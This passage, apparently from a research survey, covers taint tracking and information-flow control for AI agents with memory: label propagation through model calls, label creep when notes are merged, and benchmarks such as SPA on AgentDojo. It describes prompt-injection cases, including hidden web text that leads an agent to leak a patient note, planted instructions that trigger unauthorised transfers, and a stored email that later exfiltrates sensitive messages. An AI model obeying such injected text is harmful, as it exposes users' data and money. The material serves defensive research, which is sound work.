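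An agent fits neither category well. Its developers usually have good intentions, like those of the Node.js packages. But the model may obey instructions in a stranger's document, and those instructions can add a branch without changing the agent's code. A document could ask the model to end its report with "Regards" if a certain deal has closed and with "Best wishes" if it hasn't. The success of explicit tracking on well-meant programs is therefore weak evidence that it will work on an agent that reads hostile text.

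### Following selected branches

A tracker does not have to choose between all implicit flows and none. Some well-meant programs contain a few branches that carry a lot of information, often where they convert data from one format to another:

```
if c = "a" then out := "a"
if c = "b" then out := "b"
```

With one such line for every character, the program copies an entire document without an explicit flow, so a tracker that ignores branches gives the copy no label.

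Kang, McCamant and colleagues (2011) designed *DTA++* for this situation. It looks for conversions that preserve the information in their input, finds the branches responsible, and passes labels through only those branches. In tests on eight Windows applications, including Microsoft Word, only a few branches needed this treatment, and following them added little overtainting. Research on quantitative information flow measures how many bits a branch can reveal, which could also help decide which branches to follow.

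Later work also supports selective tracking. Hough and Bell (2021), in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, limited how far a branch's label extends through the code after it. They compared their method with existing policies on 48 tests based on popular programs, and it had the highest F1 score on 43. The F1 score penalises both missed labels and unnecessary ones.

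Selective tracking therefore works when someone can identify the branches that matter. In a program with no hostile author, these branches tend to occur in recognisable places, and a tool that has found them can reuse the rules in later runs. A malware author can spread the same information over many branches that look unimportant. Selective tracking is also hard to apply to a language model, because the model's code has no separate branch for each decision it makes about a text.

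### Storage and the size of a label

How much data shares a label also affects the error rate. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) tracked private data, such as a phone's location, through Android apps while people used them. It gave each variable its own label but, to stay fast, kept only one label per array, file and message between apps.

Suppose an app stores a harmless number in the first position of an array and the user's location in the second. The whole array now carries the location label, so the number also carries it when the app reads it. Likewise, once an app has written one private item to a file, everything it later reads from that file carries the item's label.

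The worst false alarms came from labelling whole messages. The number that identifies a mobile subscriber begins with codes for the country and the network, which Android uses widely as settings. When Enck and colleagues labelled this number, every message that included one of the codes was labelled in full, and the label spread through the system. They concluded that such data needs separate labels within each message.

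TaintDroid slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14% and revealed 68 possible misuses of private data in 30 popular apps. But it did not track implicit flows, partly for speed, and Enck and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious app could use them to leak data.

Recent trackers still leave out implicit flows. In *Mystra*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present one that follows only explicit flows in JavaScript and Python programs. They argue that tracking implicit flows has not been shown to catch more vulnerabilities of the kind they study, and point to another tracker that does follow implicit flows and makes programs 36.7 times slower. Their own tracker made programs 1.85 times slower and detected 471 of 493 known JavaScript vulnerabilities. In two of the 22 it missed, the attacker's input determined only where the program wrote a value, much like the address problem that Schwartz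 and colleagues described.

The tracker raised no false alarms when Zhang and colleagues repeated the attacks on 141 packages whose developers had fixed the vulnerability. But they tested only attack inputs, so the result does not show how often the tracker would interrupt ordinary use.

The tracker attaches labels to data in a running program, but it loses those labels when the program writes the data to a file, unless someone has written a rule to preserve them. Such a rule saves the label under the file's path when the program writes the file and restores it when the program reads from the same path, so the tracker needs the path. In one Python application, the write operation did not pass the path to the tracker, and the label was lost.

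Databases are harder still, as Zhang and colleagues found with n8n, a program for automating office tasks. An attacker could submit a web form whose contents n8n saved in a database, later read back, and ran as code. The tracker followed the form to three database writes but could not connect those writes to the later read, because it would have had to work out from each query which records it would return.

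The same run also overtainted. When n8n merged objects, labels from the form spread to unrelated strings and caused two false alarms at a file operation. Zhang and colleagues tested 19 recent vulnerabilities, and their tracker followed all of them the whole way except this one and the one in the Python application. In both, the attack passed through storage.

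## What label a language model's output should carry

A taint tracker treats a call to a language model as a single step that takes a prompt and returns text. It has to label that text without following the data inside the step.

### Why any input may matter

A language model breaks its prompt into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Most current models are transformers, in which information moves between tokens through *attention*. A model has many attention units, or *heads*. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and takes in more from the tokens with higher weights. The formula for these weights never gives exactly zero. Some layers ignore tokens beyond a certain distance, but information can still cross that distance by passing through the tokens in between. Each new token joins the text from which the model computes the next one,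 so an influence on one word can spread to the rest of the reply.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sightline* that it is not safe in general to disregard tokens with tiny weights. They constructed a head in which a note's content sets the note's own weight. With one content, the weight is about two billionths and the note appears to play no part. With another, the weight is close to 1 and the model writes a different token. They compare this to a branch not taken, because in both cases the record of one run does not show what a different input would have done. This head is artificial, and in their tests on Qwen3-8B, every input that affected the output had a weight of at least 0.01 in at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads. Weights can therefore be good evidence, but they cannot prove that an input had no effect.

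Testing the model from outside also cannot practically show that a note has no effect. The tester would have to show that replacing the note with any other text leaves the probability of every reply unchanged, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible notes of 100 tokens.

### The union rule

Without looking inside the model, the only rule known to be sound is the union rule. It assumes that everything in the prompt affected everything in the output:

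```
L(output) = L(x₁) ⊕ L(x₂) ⊕ … ⊕ L(xₙ)
```

Here L means "the label of", ⊕ is Denning's combination of labels, and x₁ to xₙ are all the items in the prompt, including the system's instructions and tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues use this rule in FIDES and describe it as "sound" but say it "may be overly conservative".

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language in which each conversation with a model carries the combined label of every message sent, and the model's reply inherits that label. The paper proves that this labelling rule can support a guarantee for a whole agent. The computer-checked proof treats the model as an arbitrary assignment of probabilities to replies, so the guarantee holds for any model, however badly it behaves.

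In the running example, the prompt contains a trusted instruction to summarise, 19 trusted notes and the note from the vendor's page:

```
L(summary) = trusted ⊕ trusted ⊕ … ⊕ untrusted = untrusted
```

For lists of readers, ⊕ means intersection, so the note with the salary figures leaves only the user allowed to read the summary.

Every sentence of the summary gets the same label, even if the summary is split into sentences afterwards, because the model wrote them all from the same prompt. To get a narrower label, the system has to put less into the prompt. Garby and colleagues' language has a command, `fork`, that runs a task in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discards the copy. In one of their examples, a program extracts postcodes from three addresses, each in its own fork, so no address can affect the answer for another. An assistant could summarise its 20 notes in 20 separate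 calls and give each sentence its own label, but then no sentence could combine information from two notes.

The formula covers the text in the prompt but not the decision to put it there. Garby and colleagues illustrate this with a program that does the following:

1. It tells the model to remember that x is false.
2. If a secret is true, it tells the model to set x to true.
3. It asks the model for the value of x.

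If the secret is false, the program never sends the second message. The conversation keeps its public label, and the reply reveals the secret. This is Fenton's leak, but through a conversation instead of a variable. Garby and colleagues prevent it with a form of no-sensitive-upgrade, which stops the program when a branch that depends on a secret tries to send a message to a public conversation. An agent faces the same problem whenever the content of one note determines whether it retrieves another.

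A designer must also decide how much of the prompt each label covers. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, token boundaries do not show which stretches of text should share a label. Practical choices include one label per message or one per source website.

### What a summary can take from its sources

In an ordinary program, you can tell from the code whether a flow is explicit or implicit. A transformer does the same arithmetic whatever instructions a note contains, so strictly speaking every flow through it is explicit. Researchers therefore classify flows by the output instead. *Ghost in the Agent* calls a flow explicit if fragments of the source appear in the output, possibly reworded, and implicit if the source determines the output without appearing in it.

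The vendor's page could affect the overnight summary in at least four ways:

| Effect of the page | Example in the summary | Would text matching notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies a fact | The vendor's account number appears exactly as on the page | Yes |
| The model restates a fact | "Payable within 14 days" becomes "the vendor wants its money in two weeks" | Exact matching would not; comparing meanings might |
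| The page asks the reader to omit something | The account number that the user saved last year is missing | No, because there is nothing to match |
| The page changes the tone | The sentence about the dentist sounds urgent | No |

Omissions are especially hard to trace, because a summary leaves out most of its input for innocent reasons. Even a copied fact can be hard to trace. If the user's note and the vendor's page contain the same account number, a match does not show which one the model used.

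*Ghost in the Agent* includes a test case for rewording. Hidden text on a web page tells an agent to paraphrase a confidential patient note in polished analyst language and put it in a research memo. The memo describes the patient's cancer treatment without repeating any phrase from the note, so exact matching does not detect the leak.

In another of its test cases, a planted search result contains an instruction to send all results to a certain web address before running any code. The agent then calls an upload tool instead of running code as it normally would. *Ghost in the Agent* treats this as an implicit flow that leaves no trace in the data. But the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the tool call, so a simple text search would have connected them. Only the choice of tool is implicit, which shows that a single action can contain both explicit and implicit flows.

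Text matching still has some value as evidence. On prompts from real programs, the Sightline researchers tried a matcher that looks for the longest stretch of text an input shares with the output. It scored about 70 out of 100 on the average of two F1 scores, one for inputs the model used and one for inputs it did not. Labelling every input as used scored about 47.

### A function without code

Trackers for ordinary programs have a similar problem with library functions that are too large to analyse or come without source code. They handle these functions with a *flow summary*, a list of which inputs can reach which outputs. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, give the example of a function that parses a web request and records it in a log. The parsing code may be complicated, but the flow summary has one entry, from the request to the log. The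 tracker applies that entry wherever a program calls the function.

Programmers can write these summaries by hand, but the work is tedious and error-prone. Kishor and colleagues instead had a language model propose each summary and a separate program check it. The checker lists every flow that the summary leaves out and tries to prove each one impossible, for example by showing that the function never changes a certain part of memory. They generated 97 summaries for functions in six large codebases, and the checker proved the summaries sound for 93% of the functions they covered. These proofs ignore implicit flows. The function in the example returns an error if the request is empty, so its caller learns something about the request, but the summary lists no flow to the returned value.

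Without a better summary, a tracker can assume that every input reaches every output. Kishor and colleagues note that this summary is sound by construction. The union rule applies the same assumption to a model call. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, applies it to ordinary commands. It combines the labels of the files and network addresses that the shell reads and attaches the combined label to whatever those inputs may have influenced.

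Someone can improve on this default for a library function by reading its code. A model call has no such code to check a proposed summary against. A single summary also wouldn't fit every call, because a model may copy an input under one prompt and ignore it under another.

### How often inputs propagate

The widely used code analysers CodeQL and Semgrep take the opposite approach. According to Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, they never treat a model's reply as a source, so they miss every flow that passes through a model. The researchers built PRISM to find a middle course between the two approaches, and while testing it they measured how often universal propagation is correct.

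They started from PromptSet, a collection of Python programs on GitHub that call language models. These programs typically have prompt templates with gaps, called *placeholders*, which they fill with data as they run. An automated agent located the calls, inferred a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code, and ran the prompts. This produced 8,119 placeholder-output pairs.

The security test used a random 10% of the collection, limited to files with at least one dangerous sink, such as a command that runs text as code or sends it to a database. This left 62 files with 353 placeholder–sink pairs. Three reviewers looked at the code, the prompt, the model's output and the sink, and judged whether an attacker who fully controlled the placeholder could get content through the model's reply to that sink. By majority vote, they found that the attacker could do so in 110 pairs.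 A tracker that assumes universal propagation raises an alarm for all 353 pairs, so it catches all 110, but only 31.2% of its alarms are correct.

The 69% figure also counts pairs in which the model used the placeholder but the program never passed the result to the sink, so it is not the share of model outputs that the union rule mislabels. Placeholders that shaped generated code reached the sink in 52 of 61 pairs, while those that the model only summarised did so in none of 11. The model made no visible use of the placeholder in only 7.0% of all 8,119 pairs. In the later Sightline study, which used other programs and four different models, the figure was 12–14%.

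If those rates applied to the overnight summary, the vendor's page would visibly affect it at least roughly seven times in eight, so the untrusted label would usually be right for the summary as a whole. Overtainting occurs because one label covers too much text, as it did when TaintDroid gave a whole array a single label. These studies did not measure how many inputs affect a given sentence, which an assistant would need to know to label the dentist's appointment.

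The rates also depend on what a judge can see in the output. In one of its errors, PRISM classed a system prompt as ignored although the prompt had shaped the style of the reply. The placeholder values were reconstructions too, and real users' data might give different results.

PRISM sorts influence into 25 categories, ranging from exact copying, through rewording, compression, and a single signal such as a rating, to no visible effect. About three quarters of placeholders fell into more than one category. Three language models assign the categories by discussion and majority vote. The tool discards placeholders with no visible effect and has another model judge whether the program's code carries the output to the sink. In its best configuration, 72.5% of PRISM's alarms were correct and it found 93.6% of the real flows. This is a large gain in precision, but the tracking is no longer sound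 because it misses 6.4% of real flows.

### What should count as a flow

How badly the union rule overtaints depends on what counts as a flow, and researchers disagree about that. Garby and colleagues require noninterference. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, their version compares the probabilities of outputs in two runs of an agent whose starting data differs only in its untrusted parts. If the agent always finishes, every trusted output must be equally likely in both runs. If it sometimes stops early, the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities can be at most the average of the two runs' chances of not finishing.

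By this standard, a label counts as overtainting only if no change to the source could alter the probability of the labelled output. If the vendor's page were longer or mentioned teeth, the model might word the sentence about the dentist slightly differently. The untrusted label on that sentence would then be correct, and so would the refusal to send the email. Almost none of the labels applied by the union rule would count as overtainting.

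Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, consider noninterference too strong for language models because any token may weakly affect any later one. They propose measuring influence in bits and intervening only when it is large. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. They estimate that 82 bits flow into the agent's recommendation from the instruction, 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the neutral text. With a limit between 16 and 82 bits, it would be overtainting to label the recommendation because of the neutral text, but not because of the instruction.

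Even a little influence from untrusted text can do great harm, since one bit can decide whether a payment goes out. Costa and colleagues let a designer accept this risk explicitly. If a model that reads untrusted text may answer only yes or no, the text can contribute at most one bit, and the designer may let the system trust the answer. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from inspecting an accepted answer whether it is harmless or a real leak.

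A more permissive view is that influence matters only if it gives an attacker control over an action. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that untrusted sources may contain information a task needs, so blocking all their influence can spoil the task. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a web page wants the page to affect the summary. On this view, the untrusted label on the dentist's sentence is overtainting unless someone who edits the vendor's page could change a detail that matters, such as the time of the appointment. PRISM's reviewers were asked a similar question about what an attacker could get to a particular sink.

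Control is hard to test for. The vendor's page in the running example contains only an account number, so a check for obeyed instructions would find nothing wrong with the payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that hostile data can do damage as an argument of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instructions. Checking sources one at a time can also fail. *The Devil is in the Context* describes attacks split across several inputs, each of which may look harmless. For example, one stored note might say that a supplier has changed banks, and another might give the new account number. A job that merges notes would combine the two.

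For confidentiality, the disagreement is mainly about implicit flows. FIDES guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which forbids the agent from putting secrets, or data computed from them, into public data but doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. If a secret affected only the agent's decision to make a public tool call, labelling the call secret would be overtainting under explicit secrecy but correct under noninterference. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would in effect forbid any tool call with public effects once the agent has called a tool that may read a secret.

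Garby and colleagues' results suggest that the stricter standard need not reduce task completion so much. They tested an agent written in their language on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with prompt-injection attacks. The agent completed about as many tasks with enforcement always on as a leading rival defence did with its policy checks switched off. The comparison covers only banking, and the tasks do not require an agent to reuse notes from earlier sessions.

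## How taint spreads when every input label is kept

The union rule never removes a label, so labels accumulate in any system that reads its own output. Staicu and colleagues measured this label creep within single runs of JavaScript programs, where it stops when the program ends. In an agent's memory, it can continue across runs, because a summary can pass its labels to another summary written a week later. Designers of shared computers faced the same problem in the 1960s.

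### The high-water mark

The System Development Corporation built ADEPT-50, one of the first systems to protect classified information in software, so that people with different security clearances could share a computer. Each file had one of four security levels, from unclassified to top secret, and could also belong to compartments, which restricted access to particular subjects.

Programs on such a system often make new files out of old ones, and the new files need a classification. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, reported in 1969 that operations staff feared too many overclassified files, while security officers feared too many underclassified ones. ADEPT-50 settled the matter with a running record of what each user's session had opened. Weissman called it the "high-water mark", after the ring that bathwater leaves in a tub:

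```
level(0) = unclassified
level(e) = the higher of level(e − 1) and the level of the e-th file opened

compartments(0) = none
compartments(e) = compartments(e − 1) ∪ compartments of the e-th file opened
```

A new file took the current mark as its classification, and the system recalculated that classification when the program closed the file. Suppose a user opens an unclassified supply list, writes a memo from it and closes the memo. The memo is unclassified. The user then reads a secret report and types up a lunch rota. The rota is secret, although nothing in it came from the report. If the memo had still been open when the user opened the report, the memo would have become secret too.

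Weissman wrote that the scheme "rarely underclassifies, and tends to overclassify" files that a session creates late. The mark could rise as high as the session's clearance, which was the lower of the user's and the terminal's. The mark reset to the lowest level at the next login, but the files kept their labels. If the next day's session opens the lunch rota, still labeled secret, the session's mark rises to secret and every file it creates afterwards is labeled secret too. The same thing happens to an agent that starts each session with a clean prompt and then loads its old notes.

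Landwehr (1981) reports in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* that ADEPT-50 ran at several sites in the Pentagon and that its users found it acceptable. But he warns that if a system routinely overclassifies files, people will routinely downgrade them, which makes mistakes and deliberate violations harder to notice. Overtainting can therefore lead to undertainting when people have to work around it.

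Landwehr also pointed out that a hostile program could copy secret data into an existing unclassified file, because the mark classified only new files. A memory store has the same gap if an agent can add text to an old note and the system doesn't recalculate the note's label.

### Floating labels

Three research systems, Asbestos (2005), HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007), also gave each running program one label instead of labelling each of its variables. In HiStar, a program must raise its own label before it can read a file more tainted than itself. After that, it can't write to anything less tainted than its new label.

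In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues illustrate this with a virus scanner, which has to read a user's private files and could leak them if an attacker took it over. Once the scanner has read the files, neither it nor any helper program it starts can send data to the network. Only the owner of a category of taint can remove it, and here the owner is a 110-line program that passes the scanner's result to the user.

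The spread of taint does no harm here because the scanner only has to report to that small program. An assistant that reads private files, however, may have to send an email afterwards.

HiStar also keeps its state for as long as its disk lasts. When the machine starts, it restores everything from the latest snapshot. Zeldovich and colleagues point out that rebooting therefore no longer gets rid of faulty programs. It doesn't clear their labels either. Each program has a ceiling, called its *clearance*, above which it cannot raise its label. A low clearance stops a program from reading some files, but it also keeps the program from becoming too tainted to do its job.

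LIO, a library for the programming language Haskell, applies the same idea to the code inside one program. It first appeared in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in Haskell* (2011), and Stefan, Russo and colleagues, in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, describe a later version. LIO maintains a *current label* that covers everything the computation can see. In Denning's notation, with d for the label of some data and e for the label of a place to write to:

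```
reading the data:      current := current ⊕ d
writing to the place:  allowed only if current → e
```

The current label "floats" above the labels of everything read so far. This handles implicit flows without analyzing skipped branches. Fenton's program must read the secret before branching on it, which makes the current label secret whichever branch it takes. No later line can write to a public variable, so nothing leaks, but harmless public writes also fail.

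Stefan and colleagues give the example of a website for reviewing conference papers. Alice asks for a list of her submissions, and the database also holds a paper by Bob. If the code reads both papers, its current label combines the restrictions on each, and it can no longer send Alice anything, not even the title of her own paper. They use "label creep" for the point at which the computation "cannot perform any useful side-effects".

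They avoid it by checking labels before reading. LIO lets code inspect the label on a wrapped value without opening it, so the website can pick out the papers Alice may see and open only those. An agent could filter its notes the same way. To email the dentist's appointment to the partner, it could retrieve only trusted notes. But this works only if the store still holds a trusted note about the appointment, and merging makes such notes rare.

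### The arithmetic of merging

Suppose a share q of the notes in a large store is tainted, and a model writes each new summary from k notes drawn at random. Under the union rule the summary is clean only if all k notes are clean, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ. So:

```
P(summary is tainted) = 1 − (1 − q)^k
```

If 5% of notes are tainted and each summary reads ten, each summary has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of being tainted. If the summaries then replace the notes and the model merges them ten at a time, each merged summary has a 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99%, chance of being tainted.

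A summary is clean only if every original note it draws on was clean, and after two rounds it draws on 100. If 5% of notes are tainted, a summary is more likely than not to carry the label once it draws on 14 originals. If only 1% are tainted, 10% of summaries carry the label after one round and 63% after two.

Each round of summarising discards most of the text but keeps every label. If the first summary leaves out the vendor's account number, the number can't be copied from the first summary into the second, but the second still carries the vendor's label. Noninterference may justify that label, but if the concern is an attacker's control over an action, the label will overtaint more often with each round.

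The same formula applies to confidentiality. If the user's partner is allowed to read 95% of the notes, the partner is allowed to read 60% of the first summaries and fewer than 1% of the second.

Taint spreads to prompts in the same way. If an agent retrieves ten random notes for a task, its prompt has a 40% chance of being tainted, even if the agent has never merged any notes. After one round of merging, the chance is 99%.

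### What slows the spread

The calculation assumes that the store keeps every label, that nobody lowers a label, and that the model chooses notes independently of their labels. It also assumes that summaries replace the notes they came from and that no new notes arrive. Real stores depart from these assumptions in ways that can help or hurt.

Take fresh notes first. Suppose a share s of new entries are summaries of k random entries, and the rest come from outside with the usual share q tainted. As the store grows, its tainted share p settles where:

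```
p = (1 − s)·q + s·(1 − (1 − p)^k)
```

With q at 5% and k at ten, if one new entry in ten is a summary, the tainted share of the store settles at about 12%, but 71% of summaries are tainted, and so are 71% of prompts built from ten random entries. If half of the new entries are summaries, about 52% of the store is tainted, including nearly every summary. Fresh notes limit the tainted share of the whole store, but they do little to keep taint out of the summaries, which are the entries written for reuse.

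Reading fewer notes at a time slows the spread per round:

| Notes read per summary | Tainted after one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 3 | 14% | 37% | 75% |
| 5 | 23% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The improvement comes from condensing fewer notes into each summary. Three rounds of pairwise merging produce a summary that covers eight notes, while two rounds of merging by tens produce one that covers 100. A summary of 100 random notes has a 99% chance of being tainted, regardless of how many rounds it takes to write.

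Grouping notes by topic can help more, because tainted notes may cluster in a few topics. A topic such as "suppliers" would collect web pages and invoices, while "health" might contain only the user's own notes. In the running example, the vendor's page would then taint the summary about the vendor but not the dentist's appointment. Suppose a store holds 1,000 notes in 100 topics of ten, and 50 notes are tainted. If the 50 fill five topics, merging by topic produces five tainted summaries, against about 40 with random grouping. If each of the 50 is in a different topic, merging by topic produces 50 tainted summaries, which is worse than random grouping.

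Grouping by topic helps less if later rounds merge across topics. Merging the 100 summaries at random in groups of ten raises the tainted share from 5% back to about 40%, so grouping by topic has delayed the spread by one round.

Keeping every input label can also fail because the system retrieves some notes more often than others. If it retrieves one tainted note every time it writes a summary, every summary is tainted, even though 999 of the 1,000 notes are clean. A note about the user's general preferences might turn up that often. An attacker could try to cause this with a page that mentions many subjects.

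A third approach divides the summary into fields, such as a date, a sum and a recipient, each with its own label. If each of five fields draws on two of the ten notes, each field has a 10% chance of being tainted, compared with 40% for a summary with a single label. The label on the sum would then not affect a check on an email's recipient. But the system must fill each field from its own notes, either with ordinary code that copies a value or with a separate model call.

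### Keeping labels between requests

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured how much strict tracking hinders an agent that stores and reuses results. In their example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

In SPA, a planner model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan may retrieve stored results, call tools, pass text to a second model that has no tools, show output to the user, branch and loop. A checker then works through the plan step by step and calculates a label for each step's inputs:

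```
L(inputs) = pc ⊕ L(x₁) ⊕ L(x₂) ⊕ … ⊕ L(xₙ)
```

The x's are the values the step uses, and pc is the program-counter label. Each label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part. The checker handles the results as follows:

- **Tool calls.** Every tool has a policy for the inputs it accepts. If the combined label breaks the policy, the checker rejects the whole plan. Otherwise the result carries the label of the inputs combined with a fixed label for the tool, because a web search returns untrusted text even when the query is trusted.
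- **The second model.** The union rule sets the label of its output.
- **Branches and loops.** The checker adds the label of the condition, or of the list that a loop runs through, to the program-counter label and checks all the steps inside.
- **Output to the user.** If an item may not be shown, SPA blacks it out and shows the rest.

The checker can examine both branches because the plan, unlike a model's reasoning, is a short text in a restricted language. Variables created inside a branch disappear when the branch ends, so a plan cannot use an unchanged variable to reveal a secret the way Fenton's program does.

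SPA stores each result as a value, its label, and a description of what the value is and which request produced it. On a later request, the planner receives only the descriptions. If it needs an old result, it adds a retrieval step to the plan, which brings back the value with its label. SPA has no step that can lower a label, so the account number is still untrusted on Tuesday and the checker rejects the payment.

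To test this, Girrens and Wang needed tasks that span several requests, but each of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which cover office work, Slack, travel and banking, is a single request. For each task, they drew a graph by hand showing which steps depend on which results. A program cut the graph into two to five parts, GPT-5.4 wrote a user message for each part, and they reviewed the messages. One task became a request to find a networking event in the calendar, followed by a request for the email addresses of the people invited. In the resulting benchmark, *AgentDojo-MQ*, the agent's stored results are kept for all the messages of one task and then deleted.

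The planner and the second model were both gpt-5.4-nano, a small model. The attack placed malicious instructions in tool outputs and was written with knowledge of the tools the attacker's goal required. Each version of the system went through 949 attack runs.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests, tracking off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
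| Single requests, tracking on | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, tracking off | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, tracking on | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |
| Several requests, tracking off, planner sees stored values | 65.9% | 66.8% | 0.6% |

With tracking on, the agent failed nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise do. The checker ended about 53% of runs on single requests and 45% of runs on several requests by rejecting the plan, usually because the plan passed an untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. Office tasks make up more than half of the weight in these percentages. If every task counts equally, tracking lowers completion from 52.6% to 27.8% on single requests and from 60.8% to 33.0% on several.

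On single requests, the loss was 35 percentage points for travel tasks, 29 for Slack, 25 for office work and 6 for banking. The banking figure may be too low. Girrens and Wang found five banking tasks that the benchmark marks as completed even if the agent does nothing, so a rejected plan could count as a success.

Tracking had little to prevent in these tests because SPA's planner never reads web pages or emails, even with tracking off, so instructions hidden there cannot change the plan. Without tracking, four of the 949 attacks on single requests succeeded, all in one banking task. Injected text passed through the second model to a sensitive tool, causing three unauthorised transfers and a password change. Tracking blocked all four. In tests with several requests, two of the attacks counted as successes despite tracking were travel runs in which the checker had rejected the plan, so they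 may be scoring errors.

The last row of the table is a control in which the planner could read the stored values themselves. Attack success was still only 0.6%, but Girrens and Wang call the attack a "weak probe" of delayed poisoning because its designers meant it to act on the current request, not to wait in storage for a later one. They therefore do not conclude that showing old content to a planner is safe. The control completed more tasks overall, but task completion rose from 56% to 81% in banking and fell from 70% to 50% in travel, which has only 20 tasks.

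SPA's results are therefore better evidence about lost utility than about protection, and even the cause of that loss is hard to identify. Many of the rejections were probably not overtainting in the strict sense. If a user asks the agent to write to everyone invited to an event, the agent has to pass the addresses from the calendar to the email tool. An "untrusted" label on them correctly records where they came from, and the task fails because the policy forbids a flow that the user wanted. Other rejections may be due to coarse labels, since SPA gives each stored result a single label however many fields it has. Girrens and Wang do not separate the two causes. They suggest labeling each field, setting separate requirements for each tool argument, and raising trust after an explicit check.

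SPA's design adds to the loss. It never gives the planner the checker's reason for rejecting a plan, because repeated attempts might let an attacker in. As a result, the planner cannot try a safer route to the same goal.

Tracking reduced the number of completed tasks by 45% for single requests and by 44% for tasks spread over several messages, so the results also don't show the compounding that the arithmetic predicts. One would expect this when episodes have at most five messages and each result stays in its own entry. An agent that merged its notes every night for months would be a much harder test.

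### Labels among several agents

Labels can also spread from agent to agent. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, without running any language model. They represented each task as a set of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others, and divided the calls among networked agents. Certain calls introduced a "high-sensitivity" label. An agent that made such a call, or received a message from an agent with the label, kept the label for the rest of the task. They chose this rule to represent agents with persistent memory.

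They measured the harm with a simple ratio:

```
utility loss = high-sensitivity tool calls / all tool calls
```

A call counts as high-sensitivity if it introduces the label or if the agent making it already has the label. The ratio measures how far labels spread, not how many calls a real policy would refuse. If four of a task's 20 calls introduce the label, the loss is at least 20% even if the label spreads no further.

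For comparison, the researchers calculated the loss in an ideal network for each task, with a direct link between every pair of agents that had to exchange results and no other links. A network's excess loss is its loss minus the ideal network's loss.

Excess loss arises when messages pass through agents that don't need them. Suppose one agent reads a salary file and sends a figure to a second agent. If the two are linked directly, only they end up with the label. In a star-shaped network, the message goes through a coordinator, which also gets the label and passes it on with every later message. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the excess loss was about five percentage points in the star, four in a hierarchy and three in a ring. A network with links between all agents matched the ideal.

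Across nine networks of five agents, denser networks almost always lost less utility. The rank correlation between utility loss and link density (the share of possible links that exist) was −0.96. Longer average paths between agents went with greater loss, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. Nine small networks are weak evidence for a general law, but the mechanism is clear, since each intermediary is one more agent that can pick up a label and keep it.

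Utility loss also fell as the number of agents rose from five to 20, because each agent's separate memory confined the labels it picked up. But every link between agents is a channel that someone has to monitor, and connecting every pair takes ten links for five agents and 190 for 20.

Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise. They point to one design in which each possible link exists with a probability of 30%, so on average it needs 70% fewer links than a fully connected network. However, they kept only networks in which every agent could reach every other, and the one that produced their good results had 70% of the possible links, which is only 30% fewer than a fully connected network.

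Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as one that handles all the banking, reduced utility loss in every network tested. It helped most in the ideal networks. In the others, the excess loss grew because labels still spread through the intermediaries.

A single agent's counterpart to the coordinator is a memory file that every session reads and updates. If one session reads an untrusted page, it can taint the file, and every later session then starts with the label. Keeping a separate file for each project would confine the taint, much as adding agents did in the simulation. Some spread would remain in any arrangement, because a task that needs a sensitive result in its next step must pass the label along with the result. Even in the ideal networks, where no message took a detour, labels reached calls that had not introduced them.

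## How taint is lost between sessions and summaries

Labels can spread through merged notes only if the memory keeps them. The untrusted label on the vendor's bank account could disappear in any of these ways:

- The memory store has no field for labels, so the agent saves only the text.
- The tracker discards its labels when the session ends.
- The agent signs the overnight summary as its own work, and later checks treat the agent as the source.
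- Nothing records that the vendor's page was among the summary's sources.
- A filter reads the summary, detects no attack and passes it as safe.
- A model estimates that the vendor's page influenced the summary too little to pass on its label.

Better record-keeping can close the gaps in storage, sessions, signatures and sources. But filters and influence estimates depend on a judgement about text, so they can lose a label even when the records are complete.

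### An attack that waits

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das et al., 2026) studies what can happen when a memory has no labels. It simulates an email assistant with long-term memory and an honest user. An attacker sends one email containing instructions, and the assistant saves them to memory while reading the inbox. The instructions have no visible effect until the user brings up a sensitive subject, such as health or taxes, perhaps weeks later. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

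A search program refined the email for each subject and each type of memory, and the researchers tested the refined emails on new conversations. In the main test, 100 harmless sessions separated the email from the sensitive conversation. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without labels in the memory. Task completion is an average over seven kinds of task, measured without an attack.

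| Type of memory | Successful attacks, no labels | Successful attacks, labels | Tasks completed, no labels | Tasks completed, labels |
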